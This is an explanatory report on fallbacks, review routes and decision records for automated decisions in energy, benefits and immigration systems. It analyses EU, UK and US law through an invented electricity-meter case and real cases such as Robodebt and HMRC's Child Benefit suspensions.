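# Fallback Procedures, Review Routes and Evidence Trails for Automated Decisions in Critical Infrastructure

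## How a technical error becomes a legal harm, and the three safeguards against it

The public bodies and companies that run essential services use software to make or prepare decisions about people. A program may stop a welfare payment, switch a household's electricity meter, issue a speeding fine or report to an employer that an applicant has no right to work. When the program is wrong, the person can lose income, heating or legal standing before any official has looked at the case, and may then spend months trying to get the decision changed. Three safeguards limit the damage: a second way to get the service or prove the right, a way to get the decision changed, and a record of how it was made.

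### Critical infrastructure, and why benefit offices belong in it

The European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities defines critical infrastructure as the assets, networks and systems necessary to provide an essential service. A service is essential if vital social functions, the economy, public health and safety or the environment depend on it. The annex lists eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial markets, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2450* (2023) lists essential services within these sectors, including electricity supply and, more broadly, the services of central-government administration. The UK government's *SRP Public Summary 2013* (2013) similarly treats an element as critical if its loss would cause deaths or have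 severe economic or social consequences.

A national benefits agency or population register can therefore count as critical infrastructure in European law. An immigration office can too, because the directive's criteria for a public administration entity include the power to issue decisions affecting people's rights to move across borders. However, the sector list includes public administration only at the central government level, and the directive excludes bodies that work in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement.

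The practical case for treating government benefit, identity and immigration systems as critical infrastructure is stronger than the legal one. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), a study of food assistance in California, points out that a wrong determination can leave applicants without basic subsistence. Employers, landlords and banks consult identity and immigration records before they deal with a person, so one false entry can shut that person out of work, housing and credit at once. A workable definition of critical infrastructure covers every service whose failure seriously harms safety or welfare, including these government systems.

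Resilience law aims to keep the service running, whereas the safeguards protect the person affected by a decision. The directive defines an "incident" as an event that disrupts the service or could significantly disrupt it. If a supplier wrongly cuts off one household, the grid keeps running, so there is no incident under the directive.

The operator is the public body or company that uses the automated system and is accountable for its decisions. The affected person is the one whose rights, money, service or status the decision changes. A rights-relevant decision has legal effects on that person or affects them about as seriously. A rights-relevant decision is adverse if it takes something away, refuses it or imposes a penalty.

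### Four kinds of system and how each fails

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) criticizes researchers for treating "AI" as a single thing. It sorts government systems by what each allows officials and citizens to do. A slightly different division works better for tracing errors.

Fixed-rule systems apply conditions that a programmer wrote down. Anyone with the code can read a rule, but reading it does not show how it will affect people. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months, which may include women on maternity leave. A faulty rule produces the same wrong result for everyone in the same position, so the harm is widespread, but rerunning the cases with the corrected rule can identify everyone affected.

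Data matching compares records from two sources and treats a match or a mismatch as a fact about a person. That conclusion can be false even when both records are correct, for example when two people share a name and birth date, or when one file holds yearly income and the other fortnightly income. The income mismatch occurred in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayment of welfare debts that people did not owe.

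A statistical scoring system estimates a probability from past cases and acts when that probability passes a threshold. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write the decision as p(x) > τ, where x is the data the operator holds on the person, p is the model's estimate and τ is the threshold. A decision can be wrong because the data are false or the estimate is poor. Even with perfect data and estimates, some decisions will be wrong because the operator chose a threshold below certainty. Suppose an agency stops payments whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 0.9. Up to one in ten of the people whose payments it stops may be innocent, even when the model works as designed. Each of these cases is a false flag, meaning that the system marks a case as ineligible, fraudulent or unlawful when it is not.

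Language-model agents are text-generating models that a developer has connected to tools that let them look up an account, issue a refund or send a letter. One of the less familiar ways they fail is by deciding too soon. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department and gave four leading AI platforms the state's unemployment-benefit law, its official guidance and a set of test cases. Some cases lacked a fact the law requires, so the right answer was to ask for more information. The platforms did so in 15 per cent of these cases on average. Detailed instructions to hold back made the platforms hold back on clear cases too. A method that forced the model to list missing facts first reached 89 per cent accuracy overall.

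Another is inconsistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, including customer-service tasks involving refunds and cancellations. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that gets a refund right in four runs out of five scores only 0.36, because nobody can predict which customer's refund will go wrong. Newer models broke the rules far less often, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation across all the models.

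The model can also change without notice. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested a model on 68 cases under an invented certification law full of nested exceptions. In March 2026 it got seven wrong, and ten repeat runs of each of the seven produced no correct answers. By April, the model offered under the same name got about one in 68 wrong. All three researchers work at Aethis, which deploys a rule engine that competes with such models, and the models they tested are no longer the newest. Even so, an operator that tested the system in March would have been running a different one in April, and the next unannounced change could make it less accurate.

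Some kinds of system also make the record harder to keep. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), rule-based and statistical systems produce one bounded decision to record, whereas agents that delegate work to one another spread the decision over many steps.

### The chain from error to harm

Real operators combine these systems, and the harm often comes from the combination. An invented case shows how.

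Lena Brandt lives in a rented flat with her two children. On 3 March, the day her electricity bill is due, she transfers €140 to the supplier with the correct reference number. The supplier's payment-matching program drops the leading zero from that number and credits the money to a stranger's account, so the supplier's payment data is now wrong.

On 31 March a fixed-rule program finds more than €100 unpaid for 28 days and, as its rule requires, sends her smart meter a command to switch to prepayment. After this adverse decision, the meter supplies power only when she has bought credit in advance, and it puts part of every top-up towards the debt.

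The immediate loss comes two days later, on the evening of 2 April, when Brandt's lights, heating and fridge go off. Brandt had €10 to last until payday, and €4 of it went to a debt that does not exist.

Meanwhile the supplier has reported the arrears to a credit reference agency, and other bodies now rely on the record. In late April a landlord sees the entry and turns down Brandt's application for a larger flat. The landlord has no reason to doubt the entry and no means of checking it.

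The supplier posted its notice in an online account she had never opened, and gave her 28 days to object. She phoned on 3 April, sent her bank statement and assumed the supplier was dealing with the matter. On 5 May the supplier replied that she should have filed a formal objection by 28 April, so she had missed the appeal deadline.

The supplier then sues for the €140, using as evidence an account statement from the same system that misplaced the payment. If the court presumes that the computer was working properly, Brandt has to prove a fault in software she has never seen. Her bank can show that the money left her account, but only the supplier can show which account it was credited to. British courts convicted Post Office branch managers in much the same position, relying on figures from the Horizon accounting software.

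More and more people and institutions act on the same technical error, and correcting the ledger in June will not by itself inform the credit agency or the landlord. In real cases, the consequences have gone further. Afane and colleagues recount how Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud. Many lost wages or tax refunds before the errors came to light, and at least one person took her own life after the state assessed $50,000 in penalties against her.

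### Which safeguard breaks which link

A fallback is another way to obtain the service or prove a right when the system is wrong or unavailable. For Brandt, it could be emergency credit that keeps the power on while the dispute is open.

The review route has two stages, human review and outside appeal. In human review, a person with power to change the decision reconsiders it after it is made, at the affected person's request. An outside appeal goes to a body independent of the operator, such as an ombudsman, tribunal or court. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) notes that internal reviews, complaints and tribunals already exist for human decisions and could be used for automated ones. Both stages differ from human involvement, which is a person's part in making the decision before the operator issues it. An employee who approves a list of meter switches every morning is involved, but Brandt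 cannot talk to him. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) reports legal scholar Claudio Sarra's argument that a "human in the loop" is not enough without a real exchange between that human and the person concerned.

A decision record holds the inputs, rules, software version, output, human actions and times for one decision. An evidence trail links decision records to the system's change, fault and access records. The operator keeps this trail so that others can check the records.

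| Link in the chain | Safeguard | In the meter case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data or code | Evidence trail | The change records lead engineers to the missing zero, and to every other payment it sent astray |
| Adverse decision | Human review | A reviewer traces the transfer and switches the meter back |
| Immediate loss | Fallback | Emergency credit keeps the power on from 2 April |
| Reliance by other bodies | Fallback, then human review | A letter confirming the dispute goes to the landlord; after the review, the supplier sends the correction to the credit agency |
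| Missed appeal deadline | Human review, outside appeal | The supplier treats the call of 3 April as an objection, or an ombudsman accepts a late one |
| Forum that presumes the computer right | Decision record, evidence trail | The court sees where the €140 went |

The safeguards depend on one another. For example, a reviewer without a decision record can only look at the same wrong balance on the screen. None of the safeguards prevents the first error. Preventing it requires testing, and checks before the decision takes effect.

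### Contestability

Contestability is the practical ability to get a decision examined and changed, but writers disagree about its scope. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics and found that the meaning was disputed, though most respondents understood it as an appeal after the decision. The design literature summarised in *Contestable Camera Cars* takes a broader view that includes opportunities to intervene throughout a system's life. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it more narrowly as the provision of information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked.

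The narrow version leaves out too much for an operator's purposes, since information alone does not switch a meter back. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a better practical test, which is whether the person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial second look, and receive an explanation and a remedy. Huang and Grote do draw a useful distinction between evidence strong enough to start a review and evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. Brandt's bank statement is plainly enough to start a review. A supplier that demands enough evidence to overturn the decision before it will look at her case is asking for evidence that only its own records contain.

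*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) points out that people can contest a decision without fully understanding how the system made it. Transparency also does not, by itself, correct a wrong decision. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* describes how Spain's Supreme Court, in September 2025, gave the non-profit Civio access to the source code of BOSCO, the program that determines who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Outsiders can now look for faults in the code, but a household that BOSCO wrongly refused still needs someone to decide its case again.

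Explanations are of limited help in challenging a wrong decision. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its file overstates her debts relative to her income. The usual automated explanation names a change that would have led to approval, so she will spot the mistake only if it happens to name the debt ratio. Showing her the file and asking whether it is right would catch the error every time. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion more formally. Standard explanation methods can show that a model errs somewhere near a person's case, but that is a weak reason to overturn the decision in the case itself. Better grounds are wrong data about the person, evidence the model left out, or equally good models that disagree about the case.

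A program that is right in 99.9 per cent of two million monthly account checks still gets 2,000 wrong every month. Its overall accuracy is a fair reason to use it, but a reviewer considering a challenge to one decision can learn almost nothing from that figure about whether Brandt is one of the 2,000.

Ferrari Zumbini found no legal system in her comparison that exempts automated decisions from judicial review, but she names five conditions for an appeal to work in practice: people know that an algorithm made the decision, they can get the information they need, judges have the technical competence, procedure can handle technical evidence and trade secrets, and suitable remedies exist. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which reports on a workshop of officials, technologists and lawyers, adds two obstacles: opaque letters and the imbalance of resources between a citizen and a government.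 Brandt had 28 days to object but no practical way of knowing about that right.

### When a harm is irreparable

A harm is irreparable when a later correct decision, even with compensation, cannot put the person back where they would have been. The supplier can refund the €140 with interest, but it cannot get Brandt the flat, which the landlord has let to someone else. Similarly, a dismissed worker may receive back pay without getting the job back, and a court that quashes a conviction cannot give back the time the person spent in prison.

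The amount in dispute is a poor guide, because losing even a small sum can do irreparable harm to someone with no reserves. A month's benefit can be repaid, but a tenant who needed it for the rent may be homeless by the time it arrives. The operator has to estimate how long the affected person can go without the service, money or status before the loss becomes permanent. The fallback has to work within that time, even if the review takes longer. If Brandt's power comes back within the hour, the supplier can take three weeks to trace her payment without much harm to her, provided it waits until it has finished before reporting to the credit agency.

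## Deciding which decisions need safeguards and what the law requires

An electricity supplier may run hundreds of automated processes, but only a few could put a household in Lena Brandt's situation. Giving every process its own fallback, review route and decision record would mean spending money on safeguards for bookkeeping processes that harm nobody. The operator therefore has to screen its decisions first to find those that need safeguards. It then has to check which decisions the law covers, because the law misses some that the screening identifies.

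### Four screening questions

The operator should screen the whole decision, from the first input to the effect on the person, because a single program can look harmless on its own, as the one that misplaced Brandt's payment does. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) likewise count several AI systems as one when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual.

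For each decision the operator asks:

1. Is there a decision about a person?
2. How serious is its effect on that person?
3. How far does the system determine the outcome?
4. How quickly does the harm become irreversible?

A decision about a person can be a database entry, a flag or a place in a queue. The European Commission gives the example of an AI tool that flags benefit applications for possible fraud but leaves the final decision to a case handler. The Commission classes this tool as high-risk because a flag can delay, suspend or end a payment. The operator therefore needs to know what happens to the person between the system's output and the final decision. If the output concerns a cable, a junction or a whole district, the decision is not about an individual, and engineering and resilience rules apply instead.

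Legal effects, such as a fine or the loss of a benefit, always count as serious. The seriousness of other effects depends on who receives the decision, so the operator should consider the most vulnerable person the system is likely to affect, such as a customer with no savings. If the decision would only annoy that person, an ordinary complaints desk is enough, and the operator should record its reasons.

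How far the system determines the outcome is a question of fact. Suppose an employee at Brandt's supplier reviews 300 proposed meter switches each morning in 50 minutes, or ten seconds each. In a month of 20 working days he sees 6,000 proposals and rejects 12. So few rejections could mean that the program is rarely wrong, so the supplier checks a random 300 of the 6,000 against bank and ledger data and finds that six were wrong. That rate of two per cent suggests about 120 wrong proposals in the month, of which he caught at most 12. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 45 to 260. Even if it was 45, he missed nearly three quarters of them, so in practice the program is making these decisions.

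The last question is how the time until harm compares with the time a review takes. For Brandt, the time until harm was two days and the review time was 32 days. When harm would come that much sooner than a review, the operator must either start a fallback automatically or stop the system from acting until a person has looked at the case.

If the answer to the first question is no, or the effect is trivial, the screening ends. Every other decision needs a review route and a decision record. The system's share in the outcome determines how sceptical a reviewer must be of its output, and how quickly harm could occur determines the deadline for the fallback.

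| Case | Decision about a person? | Effect | System's part | Time until harm may be irreversible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote switch to prepayment | Yes | Power stops when credit runs out | Program switches the meter, or staff approve a list | Hours to days | Automatic fallback, review and record |
| Refusal of an electricity discount | Yes | Higher bills, possibly arrears | Program decides who is eligible | Weeks to months | Review and record; provisional discount if arrears threaten |
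| Speeding penalty | Yes, usually the registered keeper | Fine, and in some countries licence points | Camera reading and number-plate match; an officer may confirm | Weeks, or less if the driver's job depends on the licence | Review before enforcement; record includes image and camera checks |
| Wrong digital immigration record | Yes, although it looks like mere data | Loss of work, housing or travel | Employers and landlords act on what the screen shows | Hours at a boarding gate, days for a job offer | Immediate alternative proof, review and record |
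| Automatic load-shedding by area | No | Dangerous for some residents | Fully automatic | Minutes for someone on medical equipment | Safety and resilience rules; screen the list of protected customers separately |

Operators are most likely to get the last two rows wrong. An immigration office may regard a status record as information and the hiring decision as the employer's. But an employer who faces a penalty for hiring someone without permission to work has little reason to question the record, so in practice the record determines whether the person can be hired.

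Load-shedding means cutting power to whole districts to keep the grid from collapsing. It can do more harm within minutes than a wrong speeding fine, but a personal appeal would be useless because the decision isn't based on any individual resident's circumstances. Many suppliers and network companies also keep a register of customers who depend on medical equipment. Refusing someone a place on that register is a decision about a person and can quickly lead to irreversible harm, so it belongs in the screening even though load-shedding does not.

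### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions made by any kind of software, including software that applies a simple fixed rule. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision.

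Under the contract and consent exceptions, the operator must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, Article 22 requires only that the law contain "suitable measures" and does not list them. Most automated decisions by benefit agencies are authorised by statute, so the safeguards for the people affected depend on what their national parliament wrote into it.

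Brandt's meter switch fits Article 22 well because a program made the decision alone and losing electricity is plainly significant. If the supplier relied on the contract exception, she could demand that a person look at her case, and Article 22 sets no 28-day limit on making that demand. But the GDPR normally gives an operator a month to respond, which is far too long for a household without power.

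Police and prosecutors fall under a separate EU directive on law-enforcement data. The directive bars solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. Whether a speeding penalty comes under the directive or the GDPR depends on which authority issues it and how national law classes the offence.

The word "solely" is the weak point, because many decisions pass through more than one organisation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a case on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, gave it a negative assessment of her. When she asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information to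 its customers, who made the decisions themselves.

The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise nobody would be accountable for the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender could not explain a calculation it had not performed. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which binds the operator even if the affected person does not invoke it.

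The ruling did not specify how strongly a decision-maker must rely on a score. The case was easy on this point because the German court that referred it had found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. The same reasoning could apply to an immigration record that employers follow without question, but SCHUFA concerned a calculated probability, and a court might treat a plain statement of status differently.

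### What the AI Act adds, and the infrastructure exclusion

The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead sets duties for "high-risk" systems, most of which Annex III lists by purpose. These duties fall on providers, who develop the systems, and deployers, who use them. An operator, as this report uses the term, is a deployer under the Act.

Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of an Annex III system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not contain the word "solely", so the right still applies when an official signs off on the decision. However, Article 86 does not oblige anyone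 to reconsider the decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

Article 27 of the 2024 text requires public bodies, private companies providing public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, the arrangements for human oversight, and how complaints will be handled if something does go wrong. An operator that has answered the four screening questions has done a fair part of this work.

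Both articles exclude point 2 of Annex III, which covers AI "safety components" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This exclusion is much narrower than an exemption for all of an energy operator's AI systems, although an operator could easily read it that way.

The European Commission reads point 2 as covering AI that directly protects the physical integrity of infrastructure, where failure could injure people or damage property, such as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network or a system that adjusts traffic lights. Components designed solely to prevent non-physical harm, including the infringement of rights, do not count. Point 2 also applies only if a member state has formally identified the company as a critical entity under the EU's resilience directive. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law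 firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this a narrow gateway. The Commission's web page of examples excludes even a system that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage, because the system is one precaution among several and cannot act by itself.

The law can therefore treat three AI systems in the same electricity sector differently. The first disconnects districts to protect a substation. If its company is a critical entity, the system probably falls under point 2, and its provider and deployer will have high-risk duties but no duty to explain under Article 86. The second decides for a ministry which households get help with their energy bills. It falls under point 5(a), on public assistance, where the European Commission expressly includes benefits for access to water and energy, so Articles 27 and 86 both apply. The third moves customers to a more expensive tariff. The exclusion does not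 apply to it because it protects nothing physical, but customers still have no right to an explanation under Article 86 unless the system fits another entry in Annex III, such as the one on credit scoring.

Whether point 5(a) applies also depends on the organisation's status, since it covers public authorities and those acting on their behalf. The Commission reads this as including a company to which an authority has delegated the task, but not one that is merely meeting its own legal obligation. Two households refused the same discount could therefore have different rights, depending on how their country arranged the scheme. The draft leaves some room for argument because it draws on a Court of Justice case about privatised English water companies, under which a private body that performs public services with special legal powers can itself be a public authority. Relief through the tax system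 falls outside point 5(a).

Adding a person to the process does not change a system's classification, but it may help a provider show that the system does only a minor task, such as sorting files or detecting duplicates, which can exempt it. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a chatbot for officials who decide on care benefits can be exempt if it supplies facts such as the applicant's age, but not if it gives legal answers tailored to the applicant's eligibility, because those influence the result. A system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal aspects such as their finances, health or behaviour, is never exempt. Providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption.

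The largest gap in the AI Act's coverage comes from its definition of AI. Under the Act, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate its output, and the recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. The Act therefore does not cover the fixed rule that switched Brandt's meter, and a program that applies written eligibility conditions for an electricity discount may also fall outside it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which averaged incomes by simple arithmetic, probably would have too.

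### Whether Article 86 already applies

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed much of the Act in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrites point (c) of Article 113 so that Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. This postpones Article 27, which is in Section 3. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, Section 4, as Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* shows, and the amended Article 113 does not postpone it. Summaries of the change leave this unclear. The law firm Cooley, for example, does not mention Article 86 in its list of obligations that kept their original dates.

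It is doubtful that anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. It applies only if there is a "high-risk AI system", and Article 6(2), which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. An affected person could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have said so if they had wanted to delay the right.

Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle to a duty to explain. In its amended form, the Act applies to providers and deployers of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Every system now making decisions was in use before December 2027, so an agency that refuses a benefit today has a good textual argument that it owes no explanation under Article 86. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August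 2030 even if the design never changes. An operator would be prudent to explain the decision anyway, because doing so takes little work and, if a court sides with the affected person, the duty has existed since August.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Article 22 restricted significant automated decisions by default, whereas an operator may now make them on most lawful grounds if it applies the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell the person about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22's stricter approach survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

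Article 22A also defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether this applies must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Article 22D allows the government to specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement or a similarly significant effect. The government could therefore close gaps quickly, or create them, without a new Act of Parliament.

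The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts because it came after Brexit, but they may take it into account. A person whose digital immigration record is wrong therefore has a weaker case in Britain than in Germany for arguing that the record is itself an automated decision. They can still demand that the Home Office correct the record.

Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, also publishes guidance for energy companies on the ethical use of AI, and issued a second edition in May 2026. The guidance is voluntary, so a household that wants a meter switch reversed has to rely on data protection law or the binding conditions in the supplier's licence. The guidance is more useful as evidence of good practice, because a supplier that ignored it would have to explain why if Ofgem investigated a breach of its licence conditions.

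### The United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. The closest is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget sent to federal agencies in April 2025. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition also covers effects on critical infrastructure and on access to government services, so it has no equivalent of the EU's exclusion.

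Agencies must apply minimum practices to high-impact AI. They must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it in operation, train the staff who run it, provide human oversight with a way to step in, and take account of feedback from users and the public. They must also offer remedies or appeals, which should give people affected by an AI-enabled decision access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency that cannot meet these practices must stop using the system unless it obtains a waiver.

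On paper, the memorandum has the most complete list of the three jurisdictions, and it is the only one to require testing, oversight and appeal in a single document. But it binds only federal agencies, not the states, the cities or the private utilities that supply most American homes. It would not have covered the Michigan system that falsely accused unemployed people of fraud, because that system belonged to a state. A later administration can also withdraw the memorandum, since it is an instruction from one part of government to another.

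### The employee who approves the list

The case of the employee who approves 300 meter switches in 50 minutes shows where these regimes differ. In the EU, data protection authorities have long held that a decision still falls under Article 22 if human involvement is only token, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the result. UK statute now sets much the same test. Given the figures above, his approvals should not count as meaningful involvement under either test. But to argue this, Brandt would need to know that he exists, how fast he works and how rarely he says no, and the supplier holds all of that information. In Britain, the supplier has to tell her about the decision only if the involvement was not meaningful, and the supplier itself is the first to judge whether it was.

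A benefits official might spend 15 minutes on each file, have full power to disagree with a fraud score, and still follow it in 97 cases out of 100. Her involvement is probably meaningful, and she may be right to follow the score. But a claimant whom the model has wrongly marked as a fraud risk faces nearly the same odds as under full automation, and loses the protection of Article 22 or 22C. If another organisation produced the score, the SCHUFA ruling may restore that protection in the EU. If the agency built its own model, a court would first have to extend the ruling to cover it.

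The AI Act and M-25-21 could fill this gap, since neither is limited to decisions made without a human. The fraud score is high-risk under the Act regardless of who signs the letter, and it is likely to be a principal basis for the decision under the memorandum. But the Act's main duties don't apply for another year, and the memorandum applies only to the federal government. A screening procedure based on how much the system influences the result, whether or not a person approves it, would cover both the employee and the official today.

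### How strict the rules should be

There is a serious case for lighter rules. The European Union justified its delay on the grounds that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that only a limited number of member states had notified their official contact points by the summer of 2026. A company that invests in meeting a vague duty may have to redo the work when the standard appears, an expense small operators can least afford.

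Broad rules can also harm the people they are meant to protect. A claimant might wait eight weeks for an overworked official when an automated approval could have spared her the delay. If the law treats human involvement as the remedy for automation, operators have a reason to hire someone just to click "approve", which slows every decision without protecting anyone. The British reform partly addresses this problem by allowing automation and attaching safeguards to it.

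But the delay also gives providers time to sell systems before the obligations apply, as well as time to prepare. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* reports critics' concern that the Act is not retroactive, so systems already on the market can stay outside it. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model after it without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. This gives a provider with a doubtful product good reason to sell the first unit before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged.

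The lack of harmonised European standards is a good reason to postpone certification and technical testing, but a weak reason to postpone anything owed directly to the affected person. For example, a supplier can read a bank statement, explain why it switched a meter or switch it back without such a standard.

Article 22 of the GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting an operator rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. In August, *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that the European Parliament was still considering the draft and that further negotiations were likely. Under the Commission's version, Brandt would keep her right to human intervention, but her supplier could more easily justify leaving the original decision to the program.

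## Checking and warning before an adverse decision takes effect

Lena Brandt's supplier switched her meter on the day its program found an unpaid balance, without first asking her for proof of payment. An operator can catch a false flag most easily before it affects the person.

### The order of the steps

The safest procedure runs as follows:

1. Flag: the system marks a case that may need action, and nothing changes for the person yet.
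2. Check: the operator compares the flag with a second source.
3. Warn: the operator tells the person what it suspects and what it will do if it gets no answer.
4. Wait: the person has time to reply and to collect evidence.
5. Decide: an official or employee weighs the flag, the second source and the reply.
6. Act: the operator stops the payment, switches the meter or issues the penalty.

The second source must not share the first one's error. If Brandt's supplier had checked her balance again, it would have seen the same €140 missing, whereas the bank's own list of incoming transfers would have shown her payment. Second sources also tend to provide good evidence in only one direction. A payroll record is good evidence that someone still lives in the country, but the lack of one proves little, because self-employed people do not appear on a payroll. An operator should therefore use such a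 source to clear people and should not treat a missing record as confirmation of the case against them.

The warning lets people correct errors that no database would reveal, such as a flight that a family booked but never took. How long to wait for a reply depends on how long the post takes and what evidence the person needs, since getting a letter from a doctor, for example, may take more than a week.

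Operators often suspend a payment at the start of an enquiry and call the suspension provisional. But a family that was counting on the money is harmed as soon as the payment stops. The suspension is therefore an adverse decision and should come last, after the checks and the warning.

### How much process must come before the loss

Not every decision justifies all six steps. Two US Supreme Court rulings provide a way to work out how many are needed. They bind only American public bodies, but their reasoning applies anywhere.

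*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned how New York City stopped welfare payments. The city gave recipients seven days' notice with reasons and let them object in writing, but offered a hearing only after payments had stopped. The court ruled five to three that the hearing had to come first. People on welfare have nothing else to live on, so an eligible person whose payments stop may be unable to buy food while waiting for a hearing, let alone prepare for one. The hearing could be informal, but the recipient had to be able to speak in person, question hostile witnesses and have an impartial official decide. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, predicted that a government unable to stop payments quickly would investigate much longer before starting them, so people in need would wait longer for aid.

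*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) went the other way. George Eldridge received disability benefits until the authorities concluded from medical reports that he had recovered. He argued that *Goldberg* entitled him to a hearing before the payments ended. The court disagreed and set out three factors for deciding such cases:

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it away wrongly, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
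3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Lawyers often condense the test into an inequality that the court did not use. Under this inequality, an extra step is worth requiring when Δp × L > C, where Δp is how much the step reduces the probability of a wrongful loss, L is the size of that loss to the person, and C is the cost of the step per case.

The court thought L was smaller for Eldridge than for the New Yorkers because disability benefits do not depend on poverty. It thought Δp was small too, since doctors' reports can be judged on paper. The first assumption did not hold for Eldridge himself. Justice William Brennan's dissent records that after the benefits stopped, the family lost its house and furniture, and Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

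Eldridge, the claimant in *Mathews*, had already received a warning and a chance to answer. The state agency had sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctor, written to him with its tentative conclusion and reasons, and offered him time to send more evidence. He had replied. The court refused him only an additional oral hearing, so the case is easy to misread as permission to act first.

Two years later the court applied the same test to a power cut. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), a city utility had billed one family on two accounts because their house had once been a duplex, and had cut them off five times. The court held that before disconnecting customers, the utility must let them take a billing dispute to an employee with authority to resolve it. Brandt would have won under that rule if her supplier had been an American city's utility. The rule usually doesn't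 apply to privately owned American utilities, because the constitutional guarantee restrains only government.

### The Child Benefit suspensions

In a recent British case, an operator dropped the check and acted before warning the people affected. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but they need not confirm this again until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a family emigrates. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, describes how HMRC looked for such families in airline records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry.

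The records were known to show only that someone planned to fly, because airlines send passenger details before departure and the UK does not collect border data on people leaving. The Home Office told HMRC that it could use the records to start an enquiry but not to settle where anyone lived.

HMRC ran a pilot in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff looked them up in the payroll tax system, PAYE, and dropped 527 who evidently still worked in the UK. Other checks removed another 79. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, suspended their payments immediately and eventually found 61 per cent of them ineligible.

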